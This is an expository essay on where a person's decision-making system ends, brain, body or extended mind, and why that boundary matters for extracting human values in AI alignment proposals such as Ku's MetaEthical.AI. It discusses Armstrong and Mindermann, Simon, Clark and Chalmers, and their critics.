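# Where a human decision-making system ends: brain, body, environment and extended mind

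## What must be fixed before values can be read from a brain

When a person takes a job or turns down a drink, some physical process produces the choice. Most of that process happens in the brain, but hormones from elsewhere in the body alter how the brain works, and people also decide with the help of lists, phones and friends. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about which of these are part of the process and which only affect it from outside. Defenders of the extended mind thesis, for instance, claim that things outside the body, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's mind.

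The disagreement matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with what people value. Some alignment proposals involve finding a person's *decision algorithm*, working out the person's values from it, and having an AI serve those values. A decision algorithm describes a system as having beliefs and preferences and turning inputs into choices. The second step, *value extraction*, means learning what a person values from a model of the physical system that makes their decisions. It requires a *boundary* between what runs the decision algorithm and what that algorithm merely responds to or acts on. One can draw the boundary around the brain, the whole body, or the person together with some tools and companions.

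June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, released in 2019 as open-source code with a commentary, describes in unusual detail how to extract a person's values. It draws the boundary of the decision-making system around the brain.

### Why look inside a person at all

In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku gives little weight to what people say they value. People's moral views come partly from reasoning and partly from bias, including the status games they are playing, and Ku counts conscious desires and stated opinions only so far as the person's own standards endorse them. For example, a man who says he hopes a rival's business will fail might drop the wish on reflection, because he thinks envy is a bad reason for wanting anything. A survey would record the wish, but Ku wants to identify the standard that would lead the man to drop it, which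 he may never have put into words.

A written answer also covers too little. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that an AI learn a model of each person and converse with the model, which would rate large numbers of possible histories one at a time, including many that would never occur to a person writing down a list of values. Unlike Ku's method, Hibbard's does not require anyone to understand how the model's inner workings explain what the person does.

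Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's values cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, so watching what people do cannot replace both interviews and brain models. They describe a person by a reward function R, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, well or badly. Together these yield the person's policy π, a full list of what the person would do in every situation, so that p(R) = π. For any reward function, some planner yields the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

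Preferring simple explanations does not help identify a person's values. Define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so someone who wants the exact opposite of R, and whose planning works against whatever they want, behaves just like the original person. The description of this second person is hardly any longer, since it only adds two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice must call or fold against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want money and, going by the odds, expect to win. Or she may want Bob, take his confidence as a sign of strong cards, and call in order to flatter him by losing. These motives are exact opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same move. The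 algorithms behind the move differ, because Alice estimates her chances from the cards if she wants money and from Bob's manner if she wants him. Someone who could read her algorithm might therefore be able to tell which motive she had.

In real life an observer could also watch Alice play other hands, such as ones where she already knew what Bob held. The paper accepts this, but replies that people who read each other's motives in that way already rely on many assumptions about human beings. It also warns that reading an algorithm works only if the variable named "Bob's behaviour" really stands for Bob's behaviour. Brain cells do not come with names, so anyone who wants to read values from a brain needs a rule for assigning beliefs and preferences to its states.

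### Matching a brain to an algorithm

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) supplies such a rule, but it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Nobody can meet either assumption today. Ku makes them to separate the philosophical problem from the engineering. The models follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in stating how each variable depends on others, so that one can work out what would happen if a variable were changed. The world and each brain have their own models. A brain's model includes a transition function, which gives the next state for each state the brain can be in.

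A model of this kind contains only physical states and what they cause, with no beliefs or wishes. To get from these states to beliefs, Ku looks for a decision algorithm that the brain runs. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), an outline from later the same year, represents this algorithm as a tuple, an ordered collection of parts. Ku describes credences (degrees of belief), causal models by which the person represents the world, and preferences in the form of utility functions, which rank outcomes. First-order utility functions concern what to do, while higher-order ones, such as the envious man's standard, concern what to value or how to decide.

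A candidate algorithm must pass a test. There has to be a translation from brain states to states of the algorithm such that two ways of moving forward always agree: run the brain and then translate, or translate and then run the algorithm. Write T for the brain's transition function, A for the algorithm and f for the translation. Leaving inputs aside, the condition for every brain state b is

f(T(b)) = A(f(b)).

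Suppose we translate a brain state as "wants water and believes the tap is in the kitchen". From that want and belief, the algorithm yields a decision to walk to the kitchen, so the translation works only if the brain's next state translates into that decision. If we instead translated the first state as "wants water and believes the tap is in the garden", the translation would fail, because the algorithm would yield a decision to walk to the garden while the person walked to the kitchen.

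Ku takes this idea from Chalmers (2012), *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which gives a general account of what it is for a physical system to carry out a computation. The agreement has to hold for all possible states and inputs, including those that never occur, or the test would be worthless. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that almost any object carries out almost any simple computation, because one can always invent a mapping that fits the states the object happens to pass through in a given ten minutes. Chalmers explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that this argument relies on a definition that requires little more than such a mapping. An object is much less likely to meet a definition that also requires reliable transitions between states. Chalmers calculates that a description with 1,000 parts, each of which can take ten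 values, places at least 10^1000 constraints on a system's behavior, so very few systems will meet them by chance.

Still, a brain that passes the test for one algorithm will pass it for many, since anything that carries out a complex computation also carries out many simpler ones. Ku's outline therefore ranks the candidates. The best algorithm compresses the brain's transition function well, so that someone who knows the beliefs and preferences needs far fewer facts about the cells to predict what the brain will do. Its credences obey the laws of probability and fit its causal models. It is instrumentally rational, in that its choices serve its utility functions at every level. It is also ambitious, meaning that it explains as much as possible of what the brain does. Ambition is needed because an algorithm that covered only the blink reflex might do well on the other criteria. People are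 not very coherent, so an algorithm that explains more of what the brain does tends to be less coherent, and the best algorithm is the one that best satisfies all the criteria together.

A description of Alice as a perverse planner, someone who systematically defeats her own wishes, scores badly on instrumental rationality, even though it may fit her behaviour and, with the signs reversed, even her brain. Armstrong and Mindermann would class this preference for instrumentally rational planners as a normative assumption, which the investigator must supply because no observation does. Ku calls it charity and connects it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing by crediting it with the beliefs and desires that would make sense of what it does.

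The states of the algorithm also need meanings. Ku starts with sense data, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds all other meanings by combining them logically and causally. A thought about a tap would be roughly a thought about the cause of certain sights and sounds.

### From the algorithm to the person's values

This search yields first-order preferences, but Ku wants an AI to serve a "rational utility function", the one that the person's decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by its own higher-order standards. Ku first tried to extract those standards from the brain and apply them directly, but the brain seemed too messy for that. The outline instead has the AI simulate all possible continuations of the person, meaning all the ways the person might go on from here. Each continuation ends up with some utility function, and a social welfare function (a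 rule for merging many rankings into one) combines them.

Three weights determine how much each continuation counts: its likelihood, how well its decisions about what to value met the person's own higher-order standards, and what Ku calls agential identity, which measures freedom from *distortion*. A distortion is a change in someone's values that does not come from meeting that person's own standards for what to value. Noise, bias and mere association all produce distortions. Agential identity is included because a simulation has to put the person in some circumstances, and these have effects of their own. With enough of these effects, the AI would be learning someone else's values.

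A reader of the outline objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste, and that quirks are much of what makes people individual. Ku answered that the definition contains no list of biases and no norm that all agents share. Whether a change is a distortion depends on the person's own standards, which can take their present quirks into account. This answer makes a great deal depend on finding the right standards and on where one looks for them, which is one reason the boundary matters. If a woman keeps her principles on a sheet of paper and consults it whenever she wonders what to care about, the paper either holds some of her standards or is an outside influence that has to meet the standards in her head.

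The last step is to combine different people's values. Different brains represent the world in different terms, so Ku first restates each person's rational utility function in terms of the events in the world that the person's concepts refer to. Ku then uses a social welfare function to find something like the centre of gravity of the results. One reader pointed out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether an AI should choose a middling outcome or an even chance of the best and the worst. Ku agreed that the rankings should cover gambles as well.

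Nobody can run this procedure. According to Ku, its only strictly uncomputable part is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and a finite approximation could replace it. The rest is computable in principle, but Ku describes the amount of computation required as "super-duper exponentially exponential". Ku offers the procedure as a definition of a person's values, and a practical AI would make its best guess at those values from ordinary data about people. Ku prefers this to Paul Christiano's proposal to extrapolate from a simulation of the whole person. But if the procedure is a definition, any assumption built into it becomes part of what "this person's values" means.

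### The brain arrives already cut out

The code, as Ku describes it, takes the boundary for granted. Its main function receives a model of the world and a set of brain models as parameters, then associates each brain with the decision algorithm it runs. It searches over algorithms and translations for a given brain. It never compares the brain with alternatives such as the brain plus the adrenal glands, or the brain without the parts that keep the heart beating. Whoever prepares the models has already made those choices, along with smaller ones such as whether to include the retina and the spinal cord.

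In the code, the world and the brains are both causal Markov models, so the function would also accept a model of a whole body, or of a married couple, in place of a brain. The search would then return whatever algorithm best satisfied the criteria for that system. Some systems would give poor results, and the scores could perhaps be used to choose between boundaries, but Ku's procedure contains no such step.

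The underlying theory of implementation has the same gap. Chalmers defines implementation for a physical system with inputs, internal states and outputs, so someone must sort these before the definition can be applied. A Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, has a head that reads and writes on a tape. Chalmers counts every square of the tape as part of the machine's internal state, and remarks that one could add separate tapes for input and output. His definition doesn't determine whether a given strip of tape is part of the machine or something the machine reads.

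Ku has a philosophical reason for explaining thought and action by processes within the brain. In the discussion of the 2021 talk, a commenter compared people to a thermostat, in which a metal spring opens and closes a switch. One cannot tell what temperature the thermostat works towards without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. The commenter argued that desires likewise involve both the brain and its surroundings, so the same brain in different surroundings might appear to have different values. Ku replied that meaning is more than reference. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals and still differ in meaning. On Ku's view, a concept includes a rule that determines what it would refer to in any possible world, and the rule itself does not depend on anything outside the brain.

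The reply is a reasonable answer to the thermostat objection, since a person's values need not change whenever the wiring outside does. But it gives no reason to think that "inside" ends at the skull, because a rule of this kind could just as well belong to a larger system. Ku's account of meaning makes the question of where the system ends more pressing, because it starts from sense data, and what counts as a sense datum depends on where that boundary is.

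### The ant on the beach

What we attribute to a creature depends on what we count as its surroundings. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave the classic demonstration of this in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), which describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant veers to climb a small dune at an angle, goes around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is an irregular series of short segments that is hard to describe. Simon attributes this complexity to the beach. The ant may follow a few rules: head roughly for home, climb steep slopes at an angle and go around obstacles.

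If we leave out the beach and try to explain the same path by the ant alone, every turn needs a cause inside the ant. The algorithm becomes a long list of movements, and someone reading preferences from it might conclude that the ant likes to turn right eleven steps from the dune. Moving the system's boundary changes the ant's apparent preferences as well as the length of the description.

Simon extends the claim to human beings, whose behaviour he also thinks is simple apart from the complexity of their environment. He protects the claim with two restrictions, both of which are decisions about the system's boundary. First, he considers only thinking and sets aside the "whole person", with "glands and viscera". He believes the claim holds for the whole person too, but in a footnote to an earlier edition of the same chapter, *The Psychology of Thinking*, he concedes that emotion and motivation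 seem to call for more physiological detail. Second, and more boldly, because people store so much in memory, he treats it as part of the environment to which a person adapts, even though it is inside the skull.

One of his own examples shows why it matters whether memory falls inside the boundary. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter must be replaced with a different digit, given that D is 5. A solver who works through the letters from the right and drops each line of attack at the first contradiction faces a search with 68 branches. A solver who first looks for revealing columns can do nearly all of it by inference, with six possibilities left to try at the end. (The column O + E = O, for example, forces E to be 0 or 9.) The two solvers may be equally quick and have the same span of attention, but they use different strategies, which they learned and keep in memory. They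 therefore run different algorithms if memory is inside the boundary, but the same simple algorithm in different environments if it is outside.

Simon's choice to treat memory as part of the environment works well for a theory of problem solving, and he treats it as an empirical question whether such a simple inner system can account for what people do. It would be a strange choice for value extraction, because a promise to a dying parent, a grudge and a religious upbringing are all held in memory and would therefore count as part of the environment.

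Simon also thinks that people's goals determine where the line falls, by defining the interface between their inner and outer environments. Someone who already knows the goals can use this rule. In value extraction, one needs the line to find the goals, so Simon's rule would be circular.

### Four roles

It helps to sort the things near the boundary by what each does for the decision. The sorting below is this reference's own, and neither Ku nor Simon uses it. The examples all come from one evening, when a party guest has to choose between driving home and paying for a taxi.

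| Role | Meaning | At the party |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A thing that does part of the deciding, and so lies inside the boundary | The brain circuits that weigh the fare against the risk of a crash |
| Setting | A changeable quantity that alters how the components decide | The alcohol in the guest's blood |
| Input | Something outside the boundary that the decision algorithm responds to | The fare that the driver quotes |
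| Evidence of values | Something that tells an observer what a person values, whether or not it helps to produce the person's decisions | Last year's bank statement, with a taxi ride after every party |

A procedure like Ku's would have to handle each role differently. It must model the components, because the algorithm describes what they do. It can vary the inputs freely, because the algorithm should specify how the guest would respond to any fare. Settings are harder to handle, because the guest may rank the options differently when sober and when drunk. Someone has to choose the level of alcohol at which to read the ranking, or decide how to combine readings from several levels. An AI without brain data could learn a good deal about the guest's values from the bank statement, but tearing it up would not change those values.

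One object can play several roles. A diary is evidence of values to a biographer and an input to the writer who rereads it. The hard cases are things whose role people dispute even when they agree on all the physical facts. The best known is a notebook that a man with a failing memory relies on.

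## Deciding what makes something part of a mind

People easily confuse what a person's desire is about with the things that do the deciding. A woman may want her brother to recover from an illness, but his lungs take no part in her decision to sit up with him. People can want things at any distance, so we cannot work out where someone's decision-making system ends from what they want.

The discussion of Ku's 2021 talk mixed the two questions. The commenter who compared people to thermostats then imagined a new superintelligence studying its first human. If that human were wireheaded, with a device stimulating the brain's pleasure centres, the AI might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met humans living as their distant ancestors did, it might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies. The brains would be much the same in both cases. Charlie Steiner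 argues similarly in *Goodhart*, an essay on how an AI might learn what people value, that inferring someone's preferences requires choosing a model of the person and of the environment they act in.

Ku answered that the way a system reasons can make its thoughts refer to things beyond its own sense data. Suppose the lights go out while a man is reaching for his cup, and he keeps reaching. A thought about whatever caused the cup-shaped sight would explain this, but a thought about the sight itself would not, because the sight has gone. On Ku's view, the man has thoughts about the cause if they better explain what his brain does.

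If Ku is right, we can find out what a person's desires are about by studying whatever does the reasoning, but we still need to know what that is. The man might have sketched the room that morning, and he might now be using the sketch, by torchlight, to find the cup. Ku's account of reference would also fit the larger system that includes the sketch.

### Tetris and Otto's notebook

The best-known case for counting things like the sketch as part of a mind is *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). The paper separates what a thought is about from what drives the thinking. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's surroundings. If a different liquid filled the rivers of a distant planet, my double there would be thinking about that liquid when he thought "water". But he and I would behave in the same way, because the difference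 between the liquids plays no part in producing our behaviour. Clark and Chalmers call Putnam and Burge's view passive externalism. They defend active externalism, the view that outside things help to drive a person's thinking while it is happening.

Clark and Chalmers's first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button to rotate it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds by button, including 200 to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds mentally. They also found evidence that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to move it into position. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a problem easier. By contrast, someone who fills a hole in a dam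 wants the physical change itself.

A future player might have a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does, and most people would call that mental rotation. The button and the computer carry out the same computation as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that they are outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers think nobody can appeal to that difference, because whether it matters is the point in dispute. They conclude that if part of the world works as a process we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the thinking. Clark later called this the parity principle.

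One objection is that a real mind is portable. The brain goes everywhere with its owner, while the Tetris button stays in the arcade. Clark and Chalmers see some merit in this, but they think the underlying requirement is reliability. Fingers used for counting are portable too, and an engineer may always carry a slide rule. The brain is also not perfectly reliable, since alcohol can impair it.

The Tetris case concerns only the processing of shapes, so someone could accept it and still hold that beliefs and desires are in the brain. Clark and Chalmers therefore turn to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down what he learns and looking it up when he needs it. When he hears about the exhibition, he finds the address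 in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. This was a standing belief, as opposed to an occurrent belief, which a person has in mind at the moment. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto had the same standing belief before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

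Clark and Chalmers reject the natural objection that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook and learned the address by looking. They say that this explanation takes "one step too many". We explain Inga's walk by her desire to see the exhibition and her belief about which street it is on, without adding that she believed her memory contained the address and then consulted it. If we added such a belief for Otto, we would have to add it to the explanation of everything else he does with the notebook, and we would learn nothing new from it. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls this objection "the Otto 2-step" and also answers that Otto is so used to the notebook that he probably has no thoughts about it when he uses it.

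This argument from simplicity, which one can try to turn into a calculation, works best when nothing goes wrong with the notebook. If Otto leaves it on a bus and rings the bus company, explaining the call requires mentioning his beliefs about the notebook. Inga sometimes has beliefs about her memory too, such as when she writes a shopping list because she knows she will forget the eggs, but she never has to contact anyone to get her memory back. Otto usually just uses his notebook to think, but when he occasionally has to think about the notebook itself, the simplest description of him may change.

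Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, and they say he believed all along that the museum was there. The two men therefore have different beliefs despite having identical brains. In a footnote, they connect the case with Chalmers's theory of meaning, which separates what a thought refers to from the kind of content that governs thinking. They say this second kind of content is normally internal to the thinking system, but here the system includes the notebook. Ku refers readers to Chalmers's work on the same subject. One can therefore accept Ku's account of meaning in full and still count the notebook as part of the mind.

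Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief must have been consciously endorsed in the past, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. Clark's later list of criteria leaves this requirement out. The implant and Otto's notebook meet those criteria, but a book in one's home library does not. Neither does searching Google on a phone, because people do not automatically trust what they find. Other people's minds count only in rare cases.

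The conditions also help with the case of the woman who keeps her principles on a sheet of paper. If she reads "be generous to strangers" and acts on it without questioning it, the sheet plausibly contains one of her standards. If she wonders whether she still agrees, she is not endorsing it automatically, and whatever she uses to judge it is a better candidate for one of her standards.

Critics have proposed deeper differences between Otto and Inga, and Clark and Chalmers answer each one. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also damage Inga's memory. Otto cannot read in the dark or in the shower, but Inga still has her beliefs while she is asleep. Looking things up is slow, but a woman whose memory was unusually poorly connected to the rest of her brain would still have beliefs, as long as she could reach them without a struggle. Otto has to use his eyes, but the robot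 in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in front of it, and they still seem to be memories. These answers show that no single difference is decisive, though they leave open whether the differences matter when taken together.

Nearly all of this concerns belief. Otto's wish to see the exhibition is in his head, and the only desire that Clark and Chalmers place outside anyone's head is a customer's taste in food, which a regular waiter remembers. We can therefore learn only a limited amount about values from the case. Someone who read only Otto's brain would find that he wants to see the exhibition and that he trusts his notebook, and would miss only where he thinks the museum is. Reading a notebook full of addresses would add little to a list of what Otto values, though it might add a great deal if the notebook were full of principles. *Desire homuncularism* proposes a stricter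 condition for goals, which is that the parts of a genuine mind must help to make up its goals and not merely serve them, as the museum's address serves Otto's.

### Coupling, content and causes

Coupling is two-way causal influence between a person and an outside thing. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that coupling never suffices to make one thing part of another. They joke, at Clark's expense, that a pencil thought two and two make four because it was coupled to a mathematician. The nerves that make a muscle contract have a very close causal connection with it but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa call the move from "Otto is coupled to his notebook" to "the notebook is part of Otto's mind" the coupling-constitution fallacy.

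In a later reply, Clark pointed out that no single neuron thinks that two and two make four either, yet neurons are parts of minds. In his view, coupling lets a notebook play a role in Otto's thinking without making the notebook itself a thinker, and whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind depends on that role. This answers the pencil objection, but if the role has to be cognitive, Adams and Aizawa can fairly ask what makes a process cognitive. They concede that psychology has no settled answer and propose their own.

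On their account, a cognitive process must involve some underived content, which means that something in it represents the world without anyone having agreed that it should. A red traffic light means "stop" because people adopted a rule. A thought about a tree means what it does because of some natural relation between brains and trees, although philosophers dispute which one. The ink in Otto's notebook, like the traffic light, gets its meaning from convention. The shapes on the screen in Tetris are the blocks the player has to turn, not representations of them.

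Clark replied that people sometimes solve logic problems by picturing overlapping circles. He argued that the overlap gets its meaning from convention, so conventional meaning can have a place in real thought. Adams and Aizawa's answer is more convincing. They say that convention explains what circles on paper mean, but a mental picture of the circles may get its meaning in the same way as a mental picture of a tree. Nobody would have mental pictures of cars if nobody had invented the car, but it doesn't follow that those pictures depend on convention for their meaning. And people could hardly establish conventions for brain states, because they can't pick out a particular state and agree on what it will stand for.

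Another of Clark's examples is harder to answer. Suppose we found Martians whose brains stored pictures of printed words and who could later call up the pictures and read them. We would surely count the pictures as part of Martian memory, although the words in them have only conventional meanings. Some human memory experts do something similar when they recall a passage by picturing the page. Clark concludes that stored items need, at most, a link to states with underived content, and Otto's notes acquire that link when he reads them. Adams and Aizawa admit they do not know how much underived content each state in a cognitive process must have, but they insist that a process with none is not cognitive. Richard Menary adds in *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010) that their condition requires a theory of what gives a brain state its content, and that they do not have one.

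The origin of the notebook's meaning may matter less for value extraction than this dispute suggests, because Ku's matching test has no condition about it. If an investigator uses a model of Otto and his notebook together, the translation can assign a belief to a pattern of ink, provided that the whole system passes the test. Anyone who wants to exclude ink because its meaning is conventional would have to add that rule to the procedure.

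Adams and Aizawa also argue from the causal processes involved. Human memory follows regular patterns. For instance, people remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, and they remember more when they can group items into chunks. Notebooks, photo albums and phones do not follow these patterns, and they have little in common with one another. Adams and Aizawa grant that radios and DVD players process information, but they think the evidence shows that these devices work on different principles from the brain, which is why a brain can recognise faces but cannot play a DVD. They doubt that any interesting laws will cover people and all their tools.

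Clark thinks it unwise to rule out such laws in advance. Geology and chemistry have different methods, yet geochemistry exists. He also suspects that the brain's own processes are varied. Conscious seeing, for example, may work quite differently from the unconscious use of vision to guide the hand. If so, requiring uniform mechanisms would mean that even the processes inside the skull don't form a single mind. This is a good reply to the claim that a mind must be a single scientific kind. But Clark had no law covering both brains and notebooks to offer, and anyone who hopes to compress a person's behaviour into a short description, as Ku does, needs some kind of regularity.

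### A lasting system or a loose role

The philosopher Robert Rupert decides what belongs to a mind by looking at what psychologists study. They test the same people on different tasks and follow them over years, so they need a subject that lasts. For Rupert, a mind is a persisting, integrated set of mechanisms that work together, in changing combinations, to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. Eyesight, memory and attention belong to the set because they contribute to nearly everything a person does. A Tetris button helps only with playing Tetris, so on this view it is a tool the mind uses rather than part of the mind.

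Defenders of the extended mind can reply that psychologists can study both the lasting person and the temporary systems people form with their tools, and that Otto may keep his notebook for years and use it for almost everything. Under Rupert's criterion, the notebook would then be part of Otto's mind, or at least a borderline case. The criterion suits value extraction fairly well, because we usually expect a person's values to affect many kinds of decision and to persist over time. A preference that disappears when someone puts down a phone might well belong to the setting or the input.

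Mark Sprevak objects from the opposite side. The extended mind thesis relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between a creature's inputs, its other states and its outputs. Loughlin's *Extended Mind, Extended Conscious Mind, Enactivism* illustrates this with two of Clark's characters. Ada is an accountant who adds up long columns by jotting down intermediate results and glancing back at them. Adder is a snake-like creature that does the same sums by wriggling on a touch screen and reading the symbols by feel. Clark thinks that both carry out the same cognitive process, because the role of each step matters and not the material that performs it.

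Functionalists often say that a Martian with green slime for a brain could have beliefs and feel pain. Sprevak argues that a theory loose enough to include such Martians must include far more than Otto's notebook. We can imagine a Martian born with a library inside its head, most of which it has never consulted. Functionalism would count the unread books as part of the Martian's mind. The parity principle would then make a human's unread books part of her mind, along with any program on her computer that she has never run. The four conditions were meant to exclude such cases, but the Martian's inner library seems to count as part of its mind without meeting them. Sprevak takes this result as a reason to reject functionalism.

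One could instead tighten the theory so that something counts as memory only if it works much as human memory does. That would exclude the library, but probably also Otto's notebook and the Martians. Or one could accept the library, but then people believe a great many things they have never heard of. Dropping the condition about past endorsement creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because a man who always looks up telephone numbers in a directory he carries would then believe thousands of facts about strangers. Keeping the condition avoids this, but it holds the notebook to a standard that many ordinary beliefs would fail, because people never consciously endorsed them.

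This is a problem for Ku as well as for Clark, because Ku is a functionalist and holds that physical states count as beliefs and desires when they play the right role. Functionalism alone gives no reason to exclude states outside the skull. To draw the boundary around the brain, Ku would need another basis, such as the criteria for a good decision algorithm or a view about who the person is.

### Only what is in mind now

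Both sides in these disputes agree that Inga's memory is part of her mind, but Gertler disagrees in *The Narrow Mind*. She accepts that Otto's notes and Inga's standing beliefs have the same status, and concludes that neither belongs to the mind in the strict sense. On her view, only occurrent states do, such as the sensations, beliefs and desires a person is having now. Standing beliefs and desires count in a derivative way, because they can become occurrent or influence occurrent states.

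She argues that the notebook adds nothing to the explanation of what Otto does, because it affects him only through the belief he forms when he reads it. Twin Otto might misread "51st" in his own handwriting as "53rd" and walk to the right street after all. If we hold the two men's occurrent beliefs fixed, changing their notebooks changes nothing. But any cause seems to make no difference once we hold fixed a later step in the same causal chain. If we hold fixed the signals that reach Otto's legs, changing his occurrent beliefs changes nothing either, so the same argument would remove those beliefs from the explanation too.

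Her second argument is about a woman called Elsa, whose thoughts an evil demon controls. The demon never sleeps, and Elsa has immediate access to the beliefs it gives her and cannot help accepting them. She gave it control willingly, because she once mistook it for a virtuous creature and wanted to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs. So the demon seems to meet the same conditions as Otto's notebook. Yet when Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, her question appears sensible, and the answer appears to be yes.

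Clark and Chalmers could reply that Elsa endorsed only the arrangement, not the beliefs the demon gives her. But they would then have to insist on past endorsement, the condition they trust least. The case is especially a problem for value extraction, because if the demon is inside the boundary, whatever it makes Elsa want is among her wants. Ku's measure of distortion might not help, because a demon inside the boundary could also supply the standards by which the procedure judges her changes of mind.

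Gertler then gives Otto a twin brother, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. The two share a notebook and cannot tell who wrote which entry. If the notebook contains Otto's beliefs, it contains Ingo's too, and the brothers share a single belief as they might share an umbrella. Each would also know the other's belief as directly as his own, while most of us think we know our own minds in a way nobody else can. Someone could accept that minds sometimes overlap, as Clark and Chalmers do for unusually interdependent couples. Gertler thinks we lose less by giving up standing beliefs.

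Clark and Chalmers had foreseen this option and called it extreme, since it would shrink the self to a bundle of passing states with little to hold it together. Gertler replies that a person's thoughts may belong together because they come from one organism, whether or not its stored memories are part of the mind. Cars from one factory likewise form a group because of their common origin, even though the factory is not a car.

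Gertler's boundary is too narrow for finding out what people value, whatever its merits as an account of the self. A father still values his children when he is too busy parking the car to think about them, and a woman in dreamless sleep still has values though she isn't thinking about anything. The standards that interest Ku are mostly standing ones like these. To find them, an investigator would have to model Gertler's factory, meaning the states and processes that produce conscious thoughts, as well as the thoughts themselves.

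### Parts and supports

Gertler remarks that taking away the notebook would change what Otto does, but so would taking away the pavement. Carl Craver's mutual manipulability test, from the philosophy of neuroscience, can distinguish the two. Under this test, a thing is part of a mechanism if changing the thing changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does also changes the thing. David Kaplan applied the test to the extended mind. The notebook passes because altering the entry sends Otto to a different street, and getting him to plan a trip leads him to open the notebook and write in it. The pavement fails because digging it up changes Otto's walk, but his planning doesn't change the pavement.

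The test is attractive because it can be carried out, but it counts too many things as part of a mind. Two tennis players constantly change each other's decisions, yet neither is part of the other's mind. Craver avoids such results by requiring that the thing already be a part of the whole. That works for a cell in a brain, which everyone agrees is part of the brain. But whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind is the question in dispute, and the requirement assumes an answer to it.

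Kim Sterelny doubts that we should look for parts of a mind at all. He argues that people build surroundings that make their minds work better, and that most of these are scaffolding, which means outside support that helps a mind work without being part of it. He compares thinking with digestion. Cooking does some of the work the gut would otherwise do, and human beings have come to depend on it, but we don't count a saucepan as part of the digestive system. Otto's notebook would be an extreme case of this common kind of support. Sterelny also points out that outside resources are often in public places where other people can interfere with them, so a sensible person keeps some watch over them and has reason not to trust them as automatically as memory.

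A defender of the extended mind may object that the saucepan analogy begs the question, because it is clearer where a gut ends than where a mind does. Still, the idea of scaffolding is mostly sufficient for value extraction. An investigator can describe how a person relies on a notebook, and predict what the person will do with it, without attributing any of the person's values to the notebook.

Richard Heersmink replaces the yes-or-no question with a set of scales. They measure how much information passes between a person and a tool, how reliable and lasting the tool is, and how much the person trusts it. They also measure how easily the person uses and understands the tool, how far the person has tailored it to personal needs, and how much it has changed the way the person thinks. Otto's notebook would score highly on most of these scales, while a borrowed guidebook would score poorly.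 The scales describe the cases well, but Ku's procedure requires a notebook to be either in the model or out of it. Somebody would need to choose a cut-off, or run the extraction with several boundaries and compare the results.

### Whose mind is it?

Clark and Chalmers end by arguing that standing beliefs are part of who a person is, so if some of Otto's beliefs are in his notebook, Otto himself is a system made up of an organism and a notebook. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

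One can accept extended minds and reject this last step. Yasuo Nakayama worked out in some detail a view on which the belief about 53rd Street belongs to a larger agent, Otto+, which has Otto and the notebook as parts. Otto himself does not have the belief until he reads the entry. This fits some things we would ordinarily say. The notebook makes up for Otto's bad memory without curing him. A student who reads the answers in a chemistry exam from hidden cards does not know chemistry, even if he carries the cards for the rest of his life. When several people on the bridge of a ship use charts and instruments to work out a position that none of them knew, we would not say that each sailor has expanded to include the whole team.

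Another argument against the extended mind concerns personal identity. After Otto starts using his notebook, the organism and the organism with its notebook are both candidates for being the same person as the earlier Otto, and both continue his mental life. Standard psychological theories of identity do not allow one person to continue as two. Clark and Chalmers could reply that there was only ever one candidate, because Otto simply grew, but this assumes the disputed claim that the notebook became part of him.

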